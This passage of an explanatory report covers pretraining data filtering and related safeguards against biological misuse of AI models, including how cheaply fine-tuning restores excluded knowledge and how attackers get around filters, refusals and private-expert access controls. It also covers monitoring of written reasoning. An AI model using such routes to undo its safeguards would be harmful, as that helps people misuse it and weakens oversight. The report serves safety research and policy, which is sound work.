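They applied the tests mainly to a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. They concluded that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, and that the improvement extended to close relatives of the viruses in the fine-tuning data but much less to distant ones. Some information relevant to the second and third questions also seemed to be present in the filtered model before any fine-tuning. If so, part of what the model learned from permitted organisms also applies to viruses, and excluding viral data can't remove it.

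Wei and colleagues found the strongest carry-over between species in the same genus, which are much more closely related than species in different families. Their finding is therefore consistent with the AISI result that narrow rules affected mainly the families they removed. Together, the results suggest that an exclusion rule should cover whole families, because a rule that lists individual species leaves their relatives in the data.

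Wei and colleagues had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they used ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not excluded these viruses. Their estimate of recovery is therefore rougher than the one from AISI's matched models. The restored ability was also modest. On the second question, the model's average agreement with laboratory results rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect, and approached ESM-2's level, which was not high either. The tests are better evidence that the exclusion was fragile than that the fine-tuned model was dangerous.

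### Why the language-model results looked better

O'Brien and colleagues described filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*, while Maiwald and colleagues describe it as not durable. The amount of computing needed to undo the filtering explains little of this difference, since it costs up to $80 for the largest protein model and, by AISI's estimate, less than $100 for the *Deep Ignorance* models. Filtering looked strong to O'Brien and colleagues because they were comparing it with safeguards that failed almost immediately, whereas AISI judged it by whether it would stop someone with a small budget.

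The availability of data is a more convincing explanation. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining data to be the main obstacle for someone attacking a filtered language model, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases, in a standard format and labeled by organism. Anyone can use the labels that guided the exclusion to find the removed sequences easily. For this reason, AISI left the cost of locating data out of its estimate, and it cautions that other kinds of model may be different.

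Nobody has tested this explanation directly. A direct test would involve making the same data harder to obtain and measuring how much this delayed attackers. There is indirect evidence that an attacker seems to need the missing data, because models trained without data on a virus family learned little about it from other families.

Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of model size within one design. Recovery took more resources at each increase in size up to 3 billion parameters, and they think it could become difficult for much larger models. But most of the biological models in Epoch AI's survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, the range in which recovery takes few resources. Evo 2, at 40 billion, is one of the largest. Epoch AI also thinks that data limits progress in biology more than computing does, so developers may have less reason to build models large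 enough for this protection to matter.

The tests differ too. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions about biology, whereas the protein models had to predict sequences, the task they were built for. It is still unknown how much of the contrast comes from the data, the size of the models or the tests.

### What virus researchers lose

Vaccine and drug developers use sequence models for the same viruses that worry biosecurity specialists. EvolutionaryScale reports that BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an earlier ESM model on proteins from the COVID-19 virus, and that the model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Other scientists used ESM models to improve antibodies against the virus. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told Zimmer, "A lot of our science rests on viruses as technology." Doctors, for instance, use viruses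 to carry genes into patients' cells.

A model trained without viral data is a worse starting point for all of this. The AISI results give some idea of the loss. The largest filtered model was clearly worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins, which helps scientists follow a changing virus. But these test scores don't show how many vaccine projects would have gone more slowly, or whether the scientists would have used another model.

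The loss is probably smaller than it looks, because researchers can reverse the exclusion as easily as attackers can. The COVID-19 project already involved fine-tuning on viral proteins. A well-staffed laboratory could do the same with a filtered model and repair most of the damage without waiting for the developer to retrain it. AISI's recovered models performed about as well as the unfiltered ones.

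Laboratories without machine-learning staff will find this harder. They would have to rely on the model as released, so the exclusion would affect a small virology group more than a pharmaceutical company, and perhaps more than a capable attacker.

### What an easily reversed exclusion is worth

Defenders of exclusion argue that an obstacle is still useful. Righetti and colleagues accept that filtering slows or deters attackers, though it doesn't block them. People who download Evo 2 and use it unchanged get a model that is poor at designing human viruses, and removing the protection has traditionally taken time and skill. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called Arc's decision "quite commendable", partly because its scientists had no official guidance to follow. Excluding the data also barely harmed the performance of AISI's models on non-viral proteins, so even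 a small benefit might justify it for a developer whose users don't study viruses.

The counterargument is that this obstacle stops few of the people capable of causing harm. Anyone who can design a virus with a sequence model and then make it can probably fine-tune the model or find a colleague who can. Righetti and colleagues expect AI agents that write code to lower the required skill further, and they call filtering on its own "increasingly brittle". Excluding the data from one model also achieves little if other models are trained on it. They judge the present risk from Evo 2 to be low even after fine-tuning, because other public models already outperform it on some of the tasks an attacker might care about.

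Developers may also rely too much on exclusion. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes pointed to filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. That justification is weak if someone with public data and $80 can undo the filtering. Epoch AI similarly warns against taking the existence of a safeguard as evidence that nobody can misuse the model. Arc Institute acknowledges that more capable versions will need further safety work.

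Some of the team behind ESM3 have since justified a release on different grounds. According to Biohub's *ESMC 6B* (2026), the model card for a newer protein model with 6 billion parameters, the developers published the weights after assessing the risks and testing for abilities relevant to misuse. They also restrict searches for controlled pathogens and toxins on their own website. Anyone who downloads the weights can avoid that restriction, so the case for publishing them must depend on the assessment.

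Both sides mostly agree that controlling access to data would make exclusion more durable. If attackers need the missing data, governments and scientists could restrict access to the most sensitive new datasets, as Righetti and colleagues recommend. They illustrate how valuable data can be with AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein shapes. They estimate that training it cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now, while the protein structures it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to produce. AISI's finding that models learned little about one virus family from the others makes access controls more promising, but the controls would come too late for the millions of viral sequences that are already public.

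A developer about to publish a model's weights should assume that someone will later train the model on those excluded sequences. If the model would be too dangerous to release without filtering, excluding the sequences doesn't make it safe enough to release.

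## Choices between full inclusion and removal

A developer that keeps control of its weights doesn't have to give every user the same model. A vaccine laboratory could use a model that can answer advanced virology questions, while the public uses one that can't. Researchers have published several ways to do this, which differ in what the developer has to train, how it controls access, and what happens if someone else obtains the weights.

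### Two models from one base

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each group of users on data that excludes whatever that group shouldn't have access to. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the gold standard but far too expensive for leading models, because every combination of permissions needs its own pretraining run.

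A researcher who worked on *Deep Ignorance* proposed a cheaper version in an online discussion of data filtering. The developer would train one model on filtered data up to the end of midtraining, then copy it. One copy would go straight to ordinary post-training and serve more than 99 per cent of users. The other would first train on the text the filter had removed, plus any other sensitive material. Only people who had registered, such as biologists, could use this second copy. The researcher guessed that the public copy might know as much as a first-year doctoral student, which is enough for most people.

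Rathi and Radford suggest much the same for closed models. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training. From this they infer that a developer could add the missing content back fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find it expensive. The developer has an advantage because its filter has already collected the missing documents. But this advantage depends on the attacker lacking good data, and the protein-model experiments showed that little of it remains when the data is public. If the company keeps the version of the model that the public uses on its own machines, attackers can't retrain it.

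The vetted copy may not be as good as a model that learned everything from the start. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models learn a subject less well from fine-tuning than from pretraining. The company also has to keep a second model running for a small number of scientists. It could reduce this cost by storing the extra knowledge in an adapter, a small set of added weights that runs on top of the shared model. Adapters may be too small to hold everything a model would learn in pretraining, though they performed well when Roland and colleagues trained them on about 40 million tokens for each of several subjects.

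### Whether filters can be precise enough

The two-model proposal was a reply to an Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse and had explained publicly why the company didn't rely on filtering to stop chemical and biological weapons. According to the employee, removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful for science. The company also expected filtering to matter less as models did more of their own research with tools.

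The *Deep Ignorance* researcher thought this was too little evidence to settle the matter. The statement omitted how elaborate the filters were, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, and whether it had tested models on textbook questions or long practical tasks. In the researcher's own project, replacing the documents had prevented most of the damage to the model's knowledge of harmless biology. Others pointed out that Anthropic's published experiment had been fairly encouraging, and asked what had changed.

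Neither side has shown that a filter can be both precise and effective in a leading model. The *Deep Ignorance* filters removed far more than the text they targeted, and the tests of harmless biology left out virology, where the filters were most likely to do damage. Anthropic hasn't published the experiments behind its employee's statement. Precision matters less with two models, because the specialists who would lose most from a broad filter get the unfiltered copy. But a student, a school teacher or a doctor who hasn't registered would still have to use the public copy, so a filter that removed most of biology would be a poor choice for it.

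Another participant objected that a model with web search can look up what was filtered from its training data. The company would then have to monitor how the model uses its tools, and if the monitoring worked, filtering would be unnecessary. Rathi and Radford argue for doing both, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to work through the subject at length in its written reasoning, which gives a monitoring system much more to detect than a short answer from memory would. This is plausible, but it assumes that the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

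### A filtered model with a restricted library

EleutherAI suggests training a model on filtered data and letting only trusted users connect it to a library of sensitive documents. This avoids the need for a second model. The company can add or withdraw documents without retraining, and it can record who consulted each one.

The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models answered questions well when given the right abstract, which suggests that retrieval could work, but a real library would also need a search system that finds the right papers. If models learn methods from a large number of examples, as they seem to in mathematics, a few retrieved documents may give them facts but not much skill. Retrieval would then help a scientist who wants a measurement more than one who wants to know why an experiment failed.

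The library protects only the documents in it. Anyone who downloads the model can connect it to a different collection, and a trusted user can copy documents out. Circuit breaking largely prevented the *Deep Ignorance* models from using the abstracts, so a developer might add it to try to stop outsiders from using their own documents. But it would also stop the model from using the library.

### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

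Gradient routing aims to get both versions from a single training run. Normal training changes all the weights in response to each piece of text. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, depending on the text. In its simplest form:

change in a weight = −η × m × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the model's error, w is the weight and η is the step size. The developer sets m to 1 to let the text change that weight, or to 0 to prevent it. If only a small, chosen part of the model can learn from text about a dangerous subject, the developer can later delete that part.

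Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*. Its main attraction is that it can work with incomplete labels. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal activity, and that position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. They call this absorption. Once part of the model has learned a topic, it helps to predict other text on that topic, so the rest of the model has less to learn from that text.

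They also trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of those stories, gradient routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, but it also made the model somewhat worse at the other stories. When they labelled all of them, the knowledge was hardest to restore by retraining if they had used filtering.

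Their test on a more realistic subject was less decisive. They trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 common words from virology and general biology to a small part of it. Deleting that part damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of the biology papers behind WMDP. They repaired the general damage with a little further training, then retrained the model on two biology documents. Its error was still 0.182 higher on the biology papers and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The knowledge was therefore partly separable, but the 0.182 increase means the model typically gave the right word only about 17 per cent less probability.

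Shilov and colleagues changed the procedure so that less of the unwanted knowledge reaches the rest of the model. They treat three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Parts of the model in use | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly on the unwanted subject | All | The removable part only |
| Clearly harmless | All except the removable part | Everything except the removable part |
| Uncertain | All | All |

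In the bilingual experiment, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. Without its removable part, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage of Spanish into the rest of the model fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

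They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined biology to the removable part. After they deleted that part, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, as many as a model trained with a strict filter and seven times as many as one treated with a standard unlearning method. Its general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5 per cent less computing. In related subjects such as medicine and chemistry, the loss was equivalent to 38 per cent of the computing, compared with 7 per cent for a filter that removed only biology articles and 67 per cent for one that also removed the related subjects.

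A developer that wants to serve both the public and vetted biologists also needs the complete model to perform well, and with the same settings it did not. Before the deletion, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15 per cent of the computing, so vetted biologists would have received a poor biology model. When Shilov and colleagues relaxed the separation, the complete model's performance in biology reached the equivalent of 70 per cent of the computing, and the public version's was 12 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for filtering. Stricter separation makes the public version safer but the vetted version worse, and nobody has yet found out how good a compromise is possible in a large model.

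### Several subjects, switched on separately

Two versions of a model may be too few, since a biologist doesn't need expertise in computer attacks. Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several subjects with a method they call GRAM. For every restricted subject, they add a small module to each layer of the model and train it on text about that subject. The company can then switch on only the modules each user is allowed to have.

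The compute ratio used to measure the results is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the same text equally well. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the fully trained ordinary model. In an experiment with children's stories on four restricted topics, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it was supposed to keep, while separately filtered models averaged 0.96. On one topic GRAM was supposed to lack, it scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65. Neither score is close to zero, presumably because children's stories are so similar to one another.

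The researchers also trained an 800-million-parameter model on real text about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, plus Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM kept and removed these subjects about as well as filtering did, and did better when they labelled only part of the text. Its results stayed close to filtering's in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between models with and without a subject widened as the models got larger. GRAM needed one training run to cover five sets of permissions, where filtering needed five.

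The separation isn't complete, because Roland and colleagues let text on a restricted subject change the shared weights about half the time. This makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but some of the knowledge may remain in the shared weights when it is off. To test for this, they fine-tuned each model on roughly half a million tokens, and GRAM resisted relearning the subject about as well as filtering did. They describe this as a test against a limited attacker and expect one with more resources to recover part of the missing ability, as with filtered models.

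A company that keeps all the modules on its servers must also keep unauthorised users from switching one on. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) addresses this problem in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their many internal networks, called experts. The method adds private experts to an existing model, and the company's authorisation system controls whether they run, regardless of what is in the user's prompt. If the authorisation is missing or garbled, they stay off.

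The guarantee holds against attackers who write deceptive prompts or pretend to have a privileged role, but not against those who can alter the weights or the software. It ensures only that the private experts take no part in an unauthorised answer. If the original model already learned the subject in pretraining, switching off the private experts won't remove that knowledge. Search tools need separate authorisation.

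Cloud and colleagues point out that security researchers and hackers use many of the same skills, so removing the skills hackers need from a model may unavoidably weaken the ones researchers need. They suggest that a developer could instead leave the knowledge in place and monitor the part of the model that holds it, treating strong activity there as a sign that someone is using a restricted ability. This is possible only while the developer runs the model itself.

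### Keeping the knowledge but marking it

Token inoculation, which Lee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, keeps all the knowledge in the model but changes when the model uses it. They further train an existing model on biology papers, placing a special marker before each sentence automatically scored as hazardous. They then fine-tune it on hazardous questions with and without the marker, teaching it to answer only when the marker is present and to refuse otherwise. The public service never inserts the marker, so the model should refuse hazardous questions there. A company could insert it for vetted users, although the method's main purpose is to make refusals more accurate.

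In a 14-billion-parameter model, token inoculation cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent. This is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. The model's average on tests of general knowledge and harmless biology fell from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent. Ordinary refusal training on similar data cut the WMDP score to 1.9 per cent, but it also cut the average on the other tests to 47.9 per cent.

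Lee and colleagues also had the models write their own answers. Judges, which were themselves language models, checked whether each reply to a hazardous question contained practical details that someone could act on:

| Method | Hazardous questions refused | Replies with practical details | Harmless virology questions refused | Harmless virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
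| Original model | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Token inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| Unlearning | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0% | 24.7% |

These figures come from one run of each method. Token inoculation led to more correct answers about virology than the other two safeguards, but it released practical details about twice as often as ordinary refusal training. A company worried mainly about leaks could reasonably prefer refusal training, the cruder method. The unlearning result also shows that scores can mislead, because a reply can be wrong overall and still contain something useful to an attacker.

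The argument for keeping hazardous knowledge is that a model needs it to distinguish dangerous questions from similar harmless ones. Lee and colleagues tested this by varying the share of marked answers that were correct during fine-tuning from 30 to 100 per cent. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs. This fits the earlier finding that models trained on token-filtered data could recognise medicine as a whole but struggled to distinguish fields within it.

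Knowledge left in the model can still leak. Typing the marker into a question didn't help an attacker, and raised the refusal rate from 86.3 to 88.8 per cent. But that is only one possible attack, and the model failed to refuse about one hazardous question in eight even when nobody was attacking it. Lee and colleagues also assume that the attacker never has the weights. Someone who stole them would have both the knowledge and a model already trained to give the answers. Token inoculation is therefore an alternative to refusal training for a closed model, but the model would need other defences before anyone published its weights.

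### Training against the subject

In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi filter medical text out of the pretraining data and then use some of it to make the model worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the reverse direction on the most medical documents to make the model less likely to predict them. The ordinary steps repair much of the damage to the model's performance on other subjects.

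In the researchers' largest model, which had 1.03 billion parameters, undoing DETER took 2.09 million tokens of medical papers. That was about 20 times as many as undoing document filtering and nine times as many as undoing token filtering. Undoing filtering followed by unlearning took 0.15 million tokens. DETER's advantage over filtering was only threefold in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, so it seems to grow with model size. However, the researchers used a weaker setting for the largest model than for the others.

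DETER's side effects were fairly small. It raised the largest model's error on biology answers by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering, and its effect on medical answers was three times as large as filtering's. Labeling mistakes may do more harm with DETER, because filtering only removes a wrongly selected biology paper from the training data, while DETER may also train the model against it.

Although 2.09 million tokens is a twentyfold increase, it is only about 0.01 per cent of the model's pretraining data, and every safeguard in the comparison eventually failed. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, DETER also lost its lead over token filtering on medical questions. DETER might usefully delay an attack on a published model, but their results don't justify publishing a model that would be dangerous once the safeguard failed.

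DETER doesn't by itself provide a version of the model for vetted users. A developer could try to make one by training the suppressed model on the missing text, but the resistance that slows an attacker would probably slow the developer too. Giving vetted users a model from a separate training run might work better.

### Comparing the options

For a company that keeps its weights closed, a second model or a restricted library looks like the most practical choice today, because both use methods that developers already understand. Gradient routing could become cheaper than maintaining several models if its results at 5 billion parameters hold for much larger models. A developer that publishes its weights can release only the version without the dangerous knowledge, and has to expect that some people will put it back.

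| Option | Open weights | Closed weights | Scientific usefulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models from one base | Publish only the filtered copy, which others can retrain | Each group uses its own copy | High for vetted users, lower for everyone else | Extra training and a second model to run |
| Restricted library | Others can connect their own documents | The company controls and records access | Better for looking up facts than for practised skill | Building, searching and guarding the library |
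| Gradient routing, including GRAM | Publish without the removable parts, which resists retraining about as well as filtering | The company switches parts on for each user | Depends on how strictly training separates the knowledge | One pretraining run, with some loss of efficiency |
| Token inoculation | Unsuitable alone, because the knowledge is still there | The model refuses unless the company adds the marker | Keeps most nearby knowledge, with some needless refusals | Further training of an existing model |
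| DETER | Slows retraining more than filtering does | Little benefit while attackers can't fine-tune | No version for vetted users, and some loss in nearby subjects | A new pretraining run with about 2 per cent more steps |

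## Who decides, and what they disclose

Whichever of these arrangements a company chooses, its own staff decide what counts as dangerous and how strict the filter should be. Everyone else, including the scientists who use the model, knows only what the company publishes about that decision, which in 2025 was very little. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they judged the result.

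### What developers disclose

Leading developers still don't answer most of those four questions. The table compares what they and one research group have published about their training data. A dash means the account gives no details.

| Model | What the developer removed | Method | Amount | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Duplicates and illegal content | Classifiers, scoring and blocking | – | – |
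| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Personal information, illegal content and unspecified unsafe content | Keywords, classifiers and matching against known files | – | – |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss (open-weight) | Hazardous biosecurity knowledge | An existing filter for CBRN content | Several biology datasets roughly halved | A rough comparison with o4-mini |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro family | Pornographic, violent and child-abuse material | "Safety filtering" | – | – |
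| Meta's models, as of 2025 | Harmful content | – | – | – |
| *Deep Ignorance* (open-weight) | Biology text related to WMDP | Word list and classifier | 8.42% of pretraining documents | Matched models, tested before and after fine-tuning |

In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic describes its filtering methods only as "including deduplication and classification". It treats the model as having reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and lists the protections it applies as a result, including real-time classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report flaws, and security against theft of the weights. Data exclusion isn't on the list, which fits the Anthropic employee's explanation that the company didn't rely on filtering. But the company has published a successful filtering experiment, and a reader can't tell whether any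 Claude model was trained with that filter.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as its first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The training data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about filtering, and the only content it mentions is personal information. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes part of an improvement in the model's alignment to the composition of its pretraining data, so the company does use training data as a safety measure.

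OpenAI was more specific about gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. In the model card, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company wrote that it had reused an existing filter to remove harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Together with the researchers' disclosure about the biology datasets, this is the fullest account in the table from a large company, but it omits the share of documents removed and any comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model. A company has more reason to explain its filter when it publishes the weights, because it can't rely on screening prompts and answers.

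Google's documents are harder to use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to an earlier model's card for information about data processing. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that its filtering "may" cover pornographic, violent and child-abuse material, and doesn't mention weapons. A reader can't tell whether "violent" includes war reporting. When Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) asked which methods Google used to acquire data, Google replied that it used most of the usual ones. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scored that answer 0.

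Research groups disclose much more. O'Brien and colleagues answered all four questions, and the developers of the protein and genome models named the biological groups they had left out. These groups risk less by disclosing, because they have fewer commercial secrets and, in the case of *Deep Ignorance*, a model too weak to pose much danger. For the leading commercial models, the 2025 finding still largely holds. A company that mentions only "safety filtering" could have removed every paper on a dangerous subject or only pornography.

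### What EU law requires

Companies now publish more documents about training data, mainly because the EU's AI Act requires it. Under Article 53(1)(d), every provider of a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers fill in a standard form, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline".

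Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the requirement to complete the form is meant to increase transparency and help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The form was not designed to reveal which dangerous knowledge a model lacks. It has one box for how the provider removed illegal content and an optional one for anything else about data processing. Virology papers are legal, so a company could remove every one of them and complete the form without mentioning it.

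The large companies have added little voluntarily. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) has "Not applicable" in the optional box, OpenAI entered "N/A" and Google left it blank. Anthropic lists its measures against illegal content as "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a little more detail, but it lists methods that the company "may" use.

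The form's figures don't help either. Providers choose one of three ranges for the amount of text they used, and both OpenAI and Anthropic chose the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens. Maynard, a blogger who has compared the summaries, points out that this range no longer distinguishes one large modern model from another. The figures also don't show how much text a company left out.

Many providers were slow to comply. According to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026), only four providers had published summaries by March 2026, all for small or open-source models. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since counted 80 summaries and identified 46 models that seem to lack one. The researchers found many of the published summaries vague or incomplete. Maynard adds that nobody keeps an official register, so finding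 the summaries takes some work.

### What other official texts recommend

The AI Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't require them to filter training data. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests ways to meet the Act's obligations and includes filtering as an example of a safety measure. The law firm WilmerHale describes the code as voluntary in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, but they can choose measures other than filtering.

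In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a second draft of its guidance on misuse risk in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary too, and it treats filtering as one of several safeguards a developer might use.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues describe filtering as promising despite its difficulties, but make no specific policy recommendations. They note that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that governments have little evidence of how well those safeguards work in real use.

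The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sets out research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. One priority is shared filters to keep weapons-related content out of training data. The Consensus describes this as an area where competitors can cooperate, because filters are easy to share and no developer benefits from training on such content. It also describes filtering as currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove from a published model. However, the Consensus stresses that it is not a policy document, so it doesn't commit any company to using a shared filter.

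Their case for sharing is convincing for child-abuse material and for instructions for making weapons. It's weaker for a filter as broad as the one O'Brien and colleagues tested, which also removed a lot of ordinary science. Developers benefit from that science and would probably disagree about how much to give up. A shared filter would therefore need to be narrow, or each company would need to set its own threshold.

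Sharing a filter could also spread its mistakes, because every company that used it would miss the same material. Most models in the BioTIER study already had the same gap in their refusals.

These two international reports are not fully independent sources of support for filtering. Stephen Casper was one of two lead authors of *Deep Ignorance*, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, and a member of the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report*. Both reports cite the *Deep Ignorance* result on resistance to fine-tuning, so their agreement shouldn't count as two further confirmations of it.

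### Reasons for secrecy and for scrutiny

The security argument for secrecy is that an attacker could use a list of removed documents to decide what to read, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. A copy of the filter could reveal nearly as much. O'Brien and colleagues kept their removed documents private as a precaution, even though they worked only with proxy knowledge. The papers used to build their word list are available only to researchers who register for access.

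Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. She said of filtering, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it."

Security is a good reason to withhold the documents, the word list and perhaps the filter, but not the share of text removed or the effect on test scores. O'Brien and colleagues published both. A company that refuses to disclose even a percentage is probably protecting its business more than public safety. Open Future (2024), a European policy organisation, accepts that companies can't share all training data openly, but argues that trade secrecy shouldn't excuse them from disclosing what the data contains when there are legitimate reasons to do so.

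Several groups have reasons to want developers to disclose what they filter. A virologist who gets poor answers from a model needs to know whether the developer deliberately left the subject out of the training data. If a company cites filtering to justify publishing a model's weights, a government needs enough detail to check whether the filter worked. Other developers could use that detail to avoid repeating the company's mistakes.

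### Could the same tools serve censors?

Secrecy about filtering also worries people who are more concerned about political control than about weapons. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who improve the methods for controlling a model's output are unintentionally building tools for censors. They regard pretraining filters as harder to misuse than other methods, because a censor would need access to the training process and a lot of computing power and expertise. But filters also have the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat information it never learned unless someone supplies it later.

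Much of Ball and Hackemann's evidence comes from China. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies filter out politically problematic information and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The Communist Party's official newspaper has also developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. They also cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government had influenced so much of the text available for training. The developers had apparently not intended this.

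The technical part of the argument applies fully to narrow exclusion. A word list and a classifier can detect political opinions as easily as biology, and a better classifier helps whoever defines what to exclude. But Chinese companies were already filtering political content before O'Brien and colleagues published their method, so better biology filters would probably add little to what a determined government can already do.

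The moral part applies much less. Ball and Hackemann count using these methods as misuse if it violates recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or challenge their decisions. They accept that safeguards are necessary to prevent serious harm and don't want alignment research to stop. When a developer excludes practical details about a weapon, it can specify the physical harm it hopes to prevent, and experts can test whether the exclusion helps. Chinese chatbots refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Nobody could write a comparable threat model for removing that event from the training data, because the exclusion would only stop people from learning about it.

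Filtering is also a poor way to remove a famous event or a common opinion from web text, because so many documents mention it. A censor could more easily train the model to refuse to discuss it, or change the hidden instructions the model receives with each request. The findings about Simplified Chinese suggest an exception when a government already controls much of what people publish in a language.

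Technical details are harder to separate from history in writing about weapons programmes, arms-control treaties and past attacks. Bioweapons and bioterrorism is one of the six topics in WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues used a word list drawn from papers associated with those questions, so their strong filter could easily have removed news reports and history books. A developer can check for this by asking the filtered model about history and policy, which BioTIER's experts think models should discuss freely.

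Ball and Hackemann's point about users who can't see what a company has decided applies even to well-intentioned exclusion. Users who get a refusal at least know that the developer is withholding something, whereas a model that never learned a subject may give them a wrong answer. Ball and Hackemann also discuss the libertarian view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance" because they let people get around unjust restrictions. Exclusion is meant to make jailbreaks useless, so it would remove that protection.

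A filter's scope could also grow. Ball and Hackemann warn that a government could extend the meaning of "harmful content" in the name of national security. They recommend competition between models so that no single company or country controls what people can learn, and a shared filter would work against that goal. The Singapore Consensus gives child-abuse material and bioweapon protocols as examples of what to filter but adds "and similar", so somebody would have to decide what else qualifies. Publishing the categories and recording every change to them would help outsiders notice if the filter began to cover politics.

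Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that some people will consider their warning exaggerated. Governments can already ban a model outright, and courts in liberal democracies can stop many abuses. But courts can't easily review a filter that nobody outside the company knows about.

### What an outside reviewer could ask to see

There is no agreed standard for reviewing a training-data filter, but published work suggests what a reviewer could reasonably request. None of the following would identify a removed document:

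| Request | Published example |
|---|---|
| The subjects removed and the stages of training covered | OpenAI named biosecurity for gpt-oss, and O'Brien and colleagues specified both stages they filtered |
| The share of documents removed at each stage | O'Brien and colleagues reported separate figures for pretraining and annealing |
| The filter's precision and recall | O'Brien and colleagues reported both for their word list |
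| The effect on dangerous and harmless knowledge | Anthropic compared models trained with and without filtering |
| The fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge | O'Brien and colleagues published the length and results of their fine-tuning attacks |

A reviewer would also need a way to check the company's figures. Ball and Hackemann propose that companies release their alignment policies, methods and datasets at least to independent auditors. To check a filter, a vetted auditor could examine random samples of kept and removed documents on the company's computers and take away only the error rates. The auditor would see some sensitive text, but a small sample reveals far less than the complete list. Bengio and colleagues mention that developers of open-weight models can give auditors full access before release.

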